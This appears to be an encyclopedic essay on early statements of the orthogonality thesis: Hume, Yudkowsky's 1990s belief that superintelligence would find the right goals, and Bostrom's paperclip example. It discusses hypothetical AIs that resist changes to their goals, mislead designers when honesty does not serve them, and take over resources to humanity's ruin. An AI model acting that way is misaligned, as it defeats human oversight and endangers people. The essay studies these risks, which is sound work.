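# Pre-2010 statements that intelligence and final goals vary independently

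## What it means for intelligence and goals to vary independently

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. A machine could be far cleverer than any human being and still care about nothing except calculating digits of pi. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he wrote that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Between 2001 and 2009, a few writers on AI, chiefly Bostrom and the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already argued for an informal version without a fixed label, referred to here as the independence claim. They used it to warn that nobody should count on a very intelligent machine to have good aims merely because it is very intelligent.

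A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to a final goal. Yudkowsky and Bostrom called these "supergoals" and "subgoals" in their texts from 2001 to 2003. If someone studies for an exam only to enter medical school, and wants to enter medical school only to treat the sick, then treating the sick is their final goal and the other two are instrumental. The independence claim is only about final goals. Everyone agrees that an agent's instrumental goals change as it gets more intelligent. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the ability to work out instrumental goals a hallmark of intelligence.

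In this debate, "intelligence" means the ability to reach goals in many situations, whatever the goals are, which is narrower than its meaning in ordinary speech. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter arrived at this sense in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) by comparing ten definitions from psychology. They found that the definitions share the idea of an individual that acts in surroundings it does not fully know and succeeds to some degree at something, but mostly leave open what that something is. Legg and Hutter summarized them as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

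A superintelligence is a mind that far outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues set a higher bar in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter. They have in mind at least a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Both definitions depend only on how well a system performs, whatever its own goals are.

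### A planner with 1,024 outcomes

A hypothetical program controls ten greenhouse vents, each either open or shut, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. The program has a model that predicts the weight of tomatoes each setting would yield. It checks all 1,024 settings and moves the vents to the one with the highest predicted harvest.

Changing one character of the code would make the program keep the lowest figure instead of the highest. The model, the 1,024 predictions and the 1,023 comparisons would stay the same, but the program would choose the vent settings with the smallest predicted harvest. A more accurate model would help the original program grow more tomatoes and make the reversed one grow fewer, without changing which figure either program keeps.

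That example illustrates the independence claim, but it is a bit too simple in two ways. First, the program checks every setting, while real searches take shortcuts. Suppose it instead started from one setting and flipped one vent at a time for as long as the predicted harvest went up. This works well if the harvest rises steadily to a single peak. But there may be several low points around the edges of the same landscape, and a program seeking the smallest harvest would then stop at the nearest one and could miss the lowest. Exhaustive search serves both goals equally well, but with cleverer methods some goals may be harder to serve than others, and how much harder is a matter of fact. Second, the program has no way to examine or revise its own ranking, which a superintelligence presumably would have.

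### Two measures that leave the goal open

Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on what the greenhouse program does, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the outcome that the agent actually achieved. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high in the agent's order of preference, and call that count *n*. With *N* possible outcomes in all,

$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2 \frac{N}{n} \text{ bits.}$$

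If 1,024 outcomes are ranked without ties, the best gives log₂(1024/1) = 10 bits, the second best gives 9, and the 512th, the last in the top half, gives 1.

The reversed program also scores 10 bits, because it too achieves the single outcome at the top of its ranking. By the original ranking, the same ruined harvest has an *n* of 1,024 and scores 0 bits. An observer therefore has to know the preferences before calculating the score. Yudkowsky saw that someone could cheat by choosing a ranking to fit the outcome. Any string produced by thirty coin flips, for example, is the top outcome of *some* ranking and would score 30 bits on it. His answer was that positing a mind with preferences is justified only when stating its preferences and power shortens the total description of what happens.

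Readers complained at the time that the number ignores effort. A program that tries all 1,024 settings scores the same as one that finds the best setting in a dozen steps. That is a gap in a measure of intelligence, but Yudkowsky did not equate the number with intelligence, which he defined as *efficient* optimization across many domains. The gap does little to weaken the independence claim, since one can also count steps without asking what the ranking is for. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such measures, still takes the preferences as an input.

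Legg and Hutter went about it differently. They wanted one score for an agent's performance across every environment that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each next action given everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a similar rule for what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets. *E* is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment. Each environment has weight 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves the weight. A 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one for about a millionth. Υ, the agent's universal intelligence, is the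 weighted sum of V over all environments in *E*.

Simple environments therefore count the most, but there are infinitely many others, and an agent must do well in many environments to score high. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it is superb in one fairly complicated environment and useless in nearly all the rest.

Legg and Hutter specify the agent's goal through a reward. The environment sends the agent a number at each step, and the agent's task is to maximize the total. They considered building a goal into each agent but decided against it because that would tie every agent to a single goal. The reward might come from winning a game in one environment, solving a puzzle in another, and losing the same game in a third. Their measure of intelligence sums the agent's performance across all these environments.

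AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, but Genewein and colleagues still use it as the theoretical end point of machine intelligence. The case for calling AIXI the most intelligent agent has weakened a little since 2007. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an unlucky choice of the initial weights can leave AIXI acting badly permanently.

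This measure only partly supports the independence claim, because it scores agents on how well they pursue the environment's reward, which may not be their goal. A brilliant machine devoted to computing digits of pi would do well on Υ only so far as it pursued reward as a means to more digits. Alexander and Hutter (2021) made the point precise in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They allowed negative rewards and defined for each agent a "dual" that acts as the original would if it mistook punishments for rewards. Much like the reversed greenhouse program, the dual uses the same ability toward the opposite end. If the programming language behind K treats rewards and punishments alike, the dual's score is the negative of the original's, and an agent that ignores rewards scores 0. Alexander and Hutter accept that the dual has negative intelligence. In Yudkowsky's terms it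 would be as powerful as the original, since he measures each agent by its own ranking.

Neither measure scores an agent higher for pursuing a good goal, but they leave the goal open in different ways. Yudkowsky's takes any ranking of outcomes as an input, while Legg and Hutter's averages over a vast range of goals that come from outside the agent.

### Hume on reason and ends

The greenhouse program's separation of prediction from ranking has a precedent in moral philosophy. David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He was attacking the view that reason and passion struggle for control of a person and that reason ought to win. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* traces that view back at least to Plato's *Republic*.

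Hume argues by elimination that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He says reasoning deals either with abstract relations, as in mathematics, or with causes and effects. Neither kind produces an impulse to act; it only directs one that comes from a desire. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what will settle his debt. Similarly, people can learn by reasoning what causes what, but they would not care if they were indifferent to both the cause and the effect. Reason cannot resist an impulse either, because only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason cannot produce one.

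Hume's second argument is that a passion cannot conflict with the truth because, unlike a belief, it does not represent anything, any more than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. He allows people to call a passion unreasonable in only two cases: when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads them to choose means that will not work. In both cases the mistake is in the judgment. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once somebody corrects him. In the terms used above, new information has removed an instrumental goal. Hume concludes that without such a mistake, no passion is contrary to reason, so someone who would sooner accept "the destruction of the whole world" than a scratched finger is not reasoning badly.

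Hume was writing about people, and he thought that nature had supplied them with benevolence, love of life and kindness to children. He did not ask whether a mind without any of these could exist and flourish. Philosophers still dispute his theory, but Bostrom points out that the independence claim could hold even if the theory is false. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them.

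### Whether the claim is true by definition

One worry is that the thesis is true by definition. If "intelligence" just means skill at reaching goals, whatever they are, then it can go with any goal. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, conceded something close to this in *General purpose intelligence*. He wrote that methods like AIXI work for whatever utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) one plugs into them, so in the extreme theoretical case the thesis "seems trivially true".

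Although the definition of intelligence leaves out goals, how well a given machine can pursue different goals depends on how it is built. The definition of speed likewise leaves out direction, yet most cars are much slower in reverse because of their gearboxes. Even AIXI, as Hutter defined it, can only maximise a reward signal from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended it to a broad class of utility functions and proved that an optimal policy exists for them. They believe they are the first to do this rigorously.

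Defenders of the claim mean it as a statement about machines that somebody could build. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls it "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition", and illustrates it with a bargain. Suppose that aliens offered people a fortune for every paperclip they made. Working out how to make a great many paperclips would pose no special intellectual difficulty, and the people at work on it would remember to eat, do research and plan ahead. On the weak form of the thesis, some possible agent pursues paperclips without being paid. On the strong form, such an agent need be no more complicated or defective than the well-paid humans, and can be at least as good at the job. (The goal does have to be achievable. No amount of intelligence will make the number of apples on a table odd and even at once.)

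The strong form could turn out to be false. Perhaps an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless they are, and the blind spot would also make it worse at science. Or perhaps some goals are harder than others for a machine to keep while it rewrites itself. Arbital reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives real weight to a version of this, in which only some goals are stable in powerful systems and goals that are good for humans may not be among them. This is a disagreement about what such systems would be like, so changing the definition of "intelligent" would not settle it. A machine that can enclose a star in solar collectors would be just as powerful if we reserved the word for agents with reasonable ends.

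In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon agree that intelligence and final goals vary independently for what they call instrumental intelligence, where somebody supplies the goal and it stays fixed. But they argue that people who worry about superintelligence usually imagine something like a human mind, only more capable, and humans reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. An argument that takes independence from one kind of intelligence and danger from the other is, they conclude, invalid. Häggström replies that he can hardly think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal or other, and sees no need for a second kind. Müller and Cannon do grant, for the sake of argument, that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible. They doubt that a mind able to think about its goals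 would keep a bizarre one, which is a separate question from whether a single-minded superintelligence could exist.

### Three claims under one name

The independence claim is really three claims, and they call for different evidence.

The *possibility claim* is that for almost any final goal, a superintelligence with that goal could exist. One workable design per goal would prove it, even if the design were odd and unlikely to be built. The *no-correction claim* is that becoming more intelligent does not by itself lead an agent to replace a bad final goal with a good one. Of the three claims, this is the one that Müller and Cannon's objection threatens. According to Arbital, it means in practice that if people fail to build a nice AI, the AI will not decide to be nice anyway. The *default claim* is that a superintelligence built without special care would probably not have goals that are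 good for humans. How probable this is depends on who builds it and how.

The greenhouse example supports these claims to very different degrees. The reversed program exists, so the possibility claim holds for that small machine and that goal. Giving the program a better model does not correct its ranking. This fits the no-correction claim but supports it only weakly, because the program has no way to change its ranking. The example provides no evidence for or against the default claim, and most people who write greenhouse software want to grow tomatoes.

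The possibility claim also doesn't imply the other two. If nearly all learning machines drifted towards kindness as they improved, and only one eccentric design kept calculating pi, the possibility claim could still be true, but the no-correction claim would fail for most machines that anyone was likely to meet. If no machine ever drifted, but ordinary engineering care was enough to give machines decent goals at the start, a malevolent superintelligence would be possible only in the way that a bridge designed to collapse is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses people who warn about AI of defending the possibility of unfriendly AI, which is easy, and then proceeding as if they had shown it to be likely. To justify that step, they need a further premise, for instance that good goals are a tiny share of the goals a careless builder might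 install.

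## Before 2001: the expectation that a superintelligence would find the right goals

Warnings about machines that pursue the wrong ends are decades older than the independence claim. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, published one in *Science* in 1960, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. By then, a checkers program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM had learned to play well enough to beat him. Wiener feared that learning machines would act too fast for people to step in, so their owners had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for scoring a victory left out something the country cared about, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival.

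In that example, people make the mistake when they choose the machine's goal. Wiener did not ask whether a more intelligent machine would notice and correct it. His warning makes sense only if the machine would not do so in time, but he gave no argument for that. He also compared intelligent machines to slaves and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", since a clever Greek slave must often have controlled his Roman master. So he expected intelligence to weaken the owner's control, but he did not say what goals the machine would pursue instead.

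In another early example, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem, and everyone dies. Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), credits the example to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The final goal is harmless, but the AI does damage by pursuing the instrumental goal of getting more hardware, which helps with almost any hard calculation. The example illustrates the possibility claim without supporting it. It assumes that an AI able to rebuild a solar system could care about nothing except a proof, and gives no reason why the AI would never come to think that people matter more.

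Two texts that strongly influenced ideas about superintelligence contain little about its motives. I. J. Good, a British statistician, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) for what he called an intelligence explosion. In Yudkowsky's summary in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until the result vastly exceeded human intelligence. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not explain what would make a machine docile, or whether it would stay docile as it got smarter.

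In *The Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He counted human extinction among the possible results. He thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. He also thought that building rules into it would not help much, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favor machines without them. Vinge passed on one hopeful idea of Good's, a "Meta-Golden Rule" of treating one's inferiors as one would like one's superiors to treat oneself. A superintelligence that expected to meet something stronger might follow that rule out of prudence, which would give it an instrumental reason to be kind without changing its final goal.

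### The argument for building a superintelligence as fast as possible

Yudkowsky at first expected superintelligences to find the right goals. In November 1996, when he was seventeen, he announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity* to a mailing list. (The Singularity was Vinge's name for the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict.) The essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. The essay also defined smartness, in a passage Yudkowsky quoted to a critic two weeks later, as what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. Like Legg and Hutter's later definition, this leaves open which goals a smart mind has, but Yudkowsky did not conclude that a very smart mind might have any goal. By his own account in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998),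 he had been sure that "the Powers will be ethical" (the Powers were superintelligences) and that he would survive and become one.

By 1997 he wanted more than a hunch. He set out to prove that creating a superintelligence was the right thing to do, and he reconstructed the attempt in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, a blog post of September 2008. With its unstated step filled in, the argument runs like this:

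1. Either some outcomes are truly better than others, or none are.
2. If none are, every outcome has a value of zero. Building a superintelligence is then no worse than anything else, and this case drops out of the decision.
3. We should therefore act as if some outcomes are truly better, even though we don't know which.
4. People have argued about which ones for some 2,500 years without an answer, so the problem is probably too hard for them, and a superintelligence should solve it.
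5. Once the superintelligence knows what is right, it will do it.
6. So if anything is right, building a superintelligence is.

The second step is a piece of expected-value arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that true values exist, and let *V(a)* be the expected value of a choice *a* if they do. Then

$$EV(a) = p\,V(a) + (1-p)\cdot 0$$

and the advantage of building over waiting is *p* times the difference between V(build) and V(wait). A smaller *p* shrinks the advantage but never changes its sign, so someone who thinks life is almost certainly meaningless should make the same choice as someone who is sure it isn't. This explains a strange calm in the 1998 post, where Yudkowsky wrote that the chances of life being meaningless, or of everyone dying, could vary between 0% and 90% without much effect on his dedication.

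He also had an answer to the old objection, usually traced to Hume, that nobody can derive an "ought" from facts and logic, because an "ought" only follows from another "ought". The young Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would show that nothing exists, given that every cause needs an earlier cause. Yet things do exist. He put morality next to consciousness and existence as a third "hard problem", guessed that the three were linked, and thought that solving them might take new physics. All this gave him one more reason to want a superintelligence and no reason to work on the question himself. (The analogy shows at most that some puzzles of this shape must have a solution. It doesn't show that this one has, or that the solution would move a machine to act.)

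The 2008 account is a reconstruction, and Yudkowsky warned in the same post that memory is fallible. He asked readers not to make him reread his old writings because it was too painful. But texts from the time support his account on the main points. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he gave a moderate probability to life being meaningless, in which case a superintelligence would find that all goals have zero value and become inactive. He set that case aside because it makes no difference to any decision about where to put one's effort. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (1999), he wrote that humanity's role in the cosmos was "to become or create our successors". Later in the FAQ, he said that an AI with a blank slate for a goal system could reason its way to a nonzero goal.

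Yudkowsky also had a practical reason to want superintelligence soon, since he expected nanotechnological war if humans stayed in charge for long. In December 1999 he wrote that whatever the AIs did would probably be better than waiting for people to blow themselves up.

### From knowing what is right to doing it

The argument depends almost entirely on step 5, which Yudkowsky says he never noticed he was assuming. He had thought of "should" as a kind of pure compulsion that would bind any mind that derived it. He had also taken for granted that whatever could compel an arbitrary mind was what people mean by "right".

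Some philosophers defend a milder form of the idea, called motivational internalism, which holds that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is thereby moved, at least somewhat, to do it. Yudkowsky's argument requires a stronger motive than this. A man who sincerely believes that eating meat is wrong may feel some reluctance and still order the steak. Step 5 works only if the judgment outweighs everything else the superintelligence wants, and if this holds for every superintelligence that someone might build in a hurry. Hume held that reasoning produces no impulse of its own, so he would have denied that the man's belief could make him even reluctant unless he already cared about animals or about doing right.

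Step 5 let Yudkowsky dismiss anyone who warned that a superintelligence might wipe out humanity. He could reply that the critic either thought wiping out humanity was right, or thought nothing was right and so had no grounds for complaint. He left out the case in which killing everyone is wrong and the machine does it anyway, perhaps knowing that it is wrong. The Riemann example is such a case, because an AI could work out the whole truth about ethics on its way to a proof and simply continue with the proof.

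Yudkowsky offered some support for the idea that a superintelligence would end up with the right goals. In *Singularity Analysis*, he divided a mind's goals into arbitrary ones, which somebody or something has imposed, and rational ones, which rest on reasons. Each time a self-improving AI rewrites itself, the rest of its knowledge supports the rational goals. Nothing else in the system supports an arbitrary goal, so if it fades at any stage, it is lost for good. "Truths are more stable under superintelligence than lies," he wrote, "and questions of morality are questions of truth." He gave an 85% chance that there is a point beyond which the rational goals are certain to prevail, at least in AIs that humans could design. He thought people who expected to still enjoy chocolate after the Singularity were engaged in wishful thinking. He found it only "very slightly plausible" that superintelligences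 could keep goals programmed into them by humans, and he warned that nobody should try it.

This directly denies the no-correction claim, and it isn't silly. Yudkowsky's evidence was that somewhat more intelligent humans have a long tradition of replacing the goals evolution gave them with their own. But evolution gave people many conflicting drives, and a person who gives one up usually does so for something else they care about. That tells us little about a machine with a single goal. The rewriting process would also remove "arbitrary" goals, those without reasons behind them, only if something in the machine looked for reasons and deleted the goals that lacked them. Others, including the engineer J. Storrs Hall, continued to expect morality to come with intelligence.

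That component became explicit in an exchange with Bostrom in February 1999. Yudkowsky told him that posthumans would find their own goals by lines of logic "totally independent of what goals they start with", and said he was reporting a formal result. Bostrom replied, "What?!?" Two days later, in *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined that each of them had designed an AI. Both AIs would use the architecture from Yudkowsky's *Coding a Transhuman AI*, with one difference. Bostrom's would start with the goal of maximizing joy, with no justification attached, and the part that checks goals for justification would either be missing or skip any goal marked "initial". Yudkowsky's would start with no goal and reason its way to one.

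Yudkowsky meant to compare how the two might go wrong, but his description also shows that whether an AI throws out its first goal depends on a check in its code, which a programmer can include or leave out. Bostrom's AI lacks that check, and if it works at all, making it more intelligent will not add one. The greenhouse program in the previous section is a tiny program of the same type.

A month later, Dan Fabulich, a member of the list, raised a difficulty with the other design. The goalless AI's reasoning began from the premise that either some goals have value or all goals have zero value. Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that this leaves out goals that have value to one agent and to nobody else. He wrote that his own goals were very real but only had value to him. Yudkowsky answered the same day that the old text was out of date and that he had separated his goal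 system from the idea of objective morality. The AI, he said, only had to assume that one of its options was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he liked.

That concession was larger than it looks, because if "most correct" can mean "most correct to the AI", two superintelligences may reach different answers without either making a mistake, and there is no longer any reason to expect the answer to be good for humans. The AI also needs some way to recognize the correct option, and its programmers have to supply that too.

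Yudkowsky did not take it for granted that people would survive. In September 1998 he told the list that he was still sure the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from "taking us apart for spare atoms". *Singularity Analysis* reduces humanity's prospects to three questions: whether superintelligences still need atoms or efficiency, whether they value humans, and whether they would upgrade humans by force. If they need atoms and see no value in humans, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions. He therefore already considered the outcome that he later devoted himself to preventing a real possibility, but in 1998 he was prepared to accept it because he assumed that a superintelligence would destroy humanity only if doing so was right.

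### How the argument came apart

Yudkowsky's first doubt came in 2000 and concerned the half of the dilemma that was supposed to cancel out, the possibility that life is meaningless. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, another of the 2008 posts, he recalls that it began with the thought that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even in that case.

Yudkowsky could have used his own premises to dismiss people's preferences. If life is meaningless, then nothing is right, including respecting those preferences. He did not do so, for a reason that had more to do with cooperation than with ethics. People who have such preferences have a motive to oppose his project and support one that would respect their wishes. This creates a conflict now, whether or not life has meaning, and the conflict could also delay the good outcome. He thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding Yudkowsky's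 new organization, the Singularity Institute. Atkins would probably rather not die even in a meaningless universe, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money under false pretenses.

The thought does more damage to the arithmetic than he saw at first. Write *W(a)* for how well choice *a* satisfies people's preferences if there are no true values:

$$EV(a) = p\,V(a) + (1-p)\,W(a)$$

Suppose the probability *p* that true values exist is 0.1. If they exist, building a superintelligence is worth 10 more than waiting. If they don't, it is worth 5 less, because it kills people who wanted to live. The old formula gives building an advantage of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The new one gives 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so waiting is better. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to put true values and human preferences on one scale. Still, the second term cancels only if people are indifferent between building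 and waiting, which they aren't if building kills them.

Yudkowsky made a related criticism of his own argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. The argument would have worked just as well had he assigned every outcome in the second case a value of 100 instead of zero, because equal values cancel whether or not the outcomes are meaningless. He had been treating utility as a substance that outcomes contain more or less of, when a utility function only records which outcomes an agent prefers and how strongly.

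In 2000 Yudkowsky regarded all this as a small problem. His fix was a fallback morality in case superintelligences do not derive motives from pure logic, and he had to work out how to write it into an AI. He later said that this work mattered, whatever his reasons for starting it, because it made him think for the first time about a machine's morality as something a programmer specifies in detail. A post from September 2000 confirms the date. In it he says he now believes, unlike two years earlier, that programmers can give an AI default goals in case there is no "meaning of life". By the following year, in *Creating Friendly AI*, he had expanded the fallback into a whole design for a "friendly" AI, one that benefits humans and does not harm them, but he did not yet say that the original plan had been wrong. He recommended a design known to be friendly as the safer choice, and he did not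 think he knew whether a superintelligence could spend its powers on paperclips.

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he dates the final break to around 2002. While writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence, he saw them as opposites, because natural selection was blind and human intelligence had foresight. Then he began a science-fiction story about a device that was neither, a physical effect that forced a certain outcome and therefore whatever had to come before it. This third example led him to look for what all three had in common. He concluded that each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an optimization process.

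He thought the word "goal" had helped to hide the problem. It suggests somebody who wants things, and people naturally ask whether such a person might come to see other goals as wiser. That question makes little sense about a device that just makes certain outcomes happen. He now pictured an optimizer as something that takes in information, uses a model to connect possible actions with outcomes, and picks actions by a utility function over the outcomes. With a suitable utility function, it "would steer the future anywhere". He concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for no purpose. Roughly, it would have turned everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. An AI that is always preparing for a goal it has yet to discover would have no reason to stop collecting means.

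The dates are less certain than the rest of the account. Yudkowsky wrote in the post that he was not sure in what order the events happened, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. One reader thought that most of it had happened about a year earlier. In January 2002 Yudkowsky was still recommending the meaning-of-life FAQ to a list member as a good place to start, though he called it a bit obsolete in the light of *Creating Friendly AI*. This fits a gradual change of view better than a sudden one. People also tend to make the story neater when they describe how they changed their minds, and this account appeared in a series of posts meant to teach clear thinking.

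The question of 2000 removed the reason for thinking that nothing could be lost by building a superintelligence, and would have done so even if a superintelligence were certain to follow any true values that exist. The idea of 2002 removed that certainty too, by describing a machine that can be given almost any goal. It supports the possibility claim to the extent that such a machine can be built and made very intelligent, but gives much less support for the claim about other kinds of minds. A commenter named Roko pointed this out under the 2008 post, writing that his own mind did not work like the optimizer Yudkowsky described. Roko accepted that a machine that maximizes a utility function will not knowingly change that function, but he had seen no evidence that other minds turn into such machines when they rewrite themselves.

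## 2002 and 2003: Bostrom's paperclip example and the argument that goals protect themselves

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bostrom tried to rank the ones that would kill everyone fairly suddenly by probability. He put a "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people might be living in. He put asteroids tenth. He thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of an existential disaster below 25%.

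The entry on superintelligence, only a few lines long, repeats the Riemann example with an unnamed mathematical problem, and Bostrom refers readers to an early version of *Creating Friendly AI* for the analysis. His own explanation is that programmers might mistakenly "elevate a subgoal to the status of a supergoal". A person who wants a proof usually wants it for some further reason, such as curiosity or a career, and wants to be alive to read it. The proof is then an instrumental goal, and everything else the person cares about limits what they will do to get it. The machine receives the proof as a final goal, without those limits.

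In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky had argued that a properly built AI would not turn a subgoal into a supergoal on its own, because it would value a subgoal only as long as it expected that subgoal to serve its supergoal. That does not help if the programmers give the AI the wrong supergoal. Like Wiener in 1960, Bostrom did not explain why a superintelligence would not notice this mistake and correct it, but he offered a reason the following year.

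### The paperclip machine

Bostrom's paperclip example appears in his short 2003 conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He listed ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies, including that artificial minds "need not have humanlike motives". He wrote that humans are rarely willing slaves, but that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its supergoal and feel no desire to revolt. He also thought it "perfectly possible" that its only goal would be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible". Such a machine, he wrote, would resist any attempt to alter that goal.

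This is the possibility claim, and Bostrom asserts it without arguing for it. He says only that the first idea is not implausible and that the second seems possible. He does warn readers not to judge a machine by human motives, which answers the objection that nobody could want only paperclips, but he gives no argument against the view that great intelligence brings sensible goals with it.

Such a reader could even cite Bostrom's definition in the same paper, which includes "general wisdom" among the fields in which a superintelligence must vastly outperform humans. If wisdom means caring about what is worth doing, a machine devoted to paperclips lacks it and so is not a superintelligence. To keep the example, Bostrom has to mean something like skill at answering questions about what is worth doing, which a machine could have without acting on the answers. He treats ethics this way later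 in the paper.

In Bostrom's paper, a well-meaning team building a superintelligence makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and the machine starts turning first the earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom does not say what the mistake is. He also describes two failures that involve no strange goal. The creators might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves, or it might bring about a world that people would now choose but that has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing.

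### Who thought of the paperclips

Bostrom cites Yudkowsky on two other points in the paper but credits nobody for the paperclips. He presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from July 28 to August 2, 2003, and it was on his website by August 5. Yudkowsky had already mentioned paperclips on the Extropians mailing list on March 11 that year, when he referred in passing to a machine intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of them. He did not present the idea as new, but nobody has found an earlier dated use.

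Yudkowsky therefore used the example publicly almost five months before Bostrom. But people usually submit conference papers long before they present them, so Bostrom may have written the passage before March. The two knew each other's work, and either could have picked up the example from the other in conversation. Yudkowsky thinks he was first. He remembers an earlier, more detailed message to one of the lists, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody has publicly produced it. In LessWrong's wiki entry on the paperclip maximizer, editors once traced the example to conversations between the two men around 2003, but later credited Yudkowsky's mailing-list post instead.

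Accounts also differ on what the example illustrates. In Bostrom's paper, programmers design the goal system badly. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a case in which people try to give an AI some other goal, but processes inside the AI produce one that looks arbitrary to humans. Tiny molecular shapes that happen to resemble paperclips then turn out to satisfy that goal with the fewest resources. Researchers now call the first failure outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment. Yudkowsky's remark of March 2003 is too brief to show which he had in mind at the time. Programmers could avoid Bostrom's failure by specifying the right goal and still run into Yudkowsky's.

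### Knowing what is right without wanting it

Bostrom agreed with much of what the young Yudkowsky had believed. "To the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit," he wrote, a superintelligence could do it better than human thinkers. If moral questions have correct answers that reasoning and evidence can reach, a superintelligence would find them more reliably. This claim did not require Bostrom to say whether such answers exist. Yudkowsky had also assumed that a superintelligence that knew what was right would do it. Bostrom did not assume this, and wrote that however good its moral thinking, its designers would have to specify its original motivations. The paperclip machine could understand ethics very well and use that understanding mainly to predict who would try to stop it from making paperclips.

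Bostrom doesn't defend this separation against philosophers who think that moral judgments motivate by themselves. They might say that a machine unmoved by its conclusions hasn't judged anything to be right. But the machine could still predict, without making any moral judgment itself, what people would conclude after long reflection. To rule out the paperclip machine, these philosophers would have to show that no machine could predict moral conclusions that well without starting to care about them.

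Bostrom wanted designers to use this knowledge. They would not always need to define a goal in full detail, because they could ask the superintelligence to estimate how people would have evaluated the possible outcomes with more time, memory and intelligence. It could also help them work out "the real intention of our request". Suppose they ask it to reduce malaria cases to zero. Killing everyone who might catch malaria would satisfy the literal request, but a machine trying to do what they meant would know that they would object.

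The paperclip machine would also know what its designers had really meant, but it would tell them only if an honest answer led to more paperclips. The proposal therefore works only if the designers first give the machine the goal of finding out what people mean and acting on it. They would still have much less to write down, since they could leave the machine to discover most of the content of human values. But Bostrom warned that they still could not be complacent about the machine's top-level goal, on which "our entire future may hinge".

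### Why an agent would keep its goal

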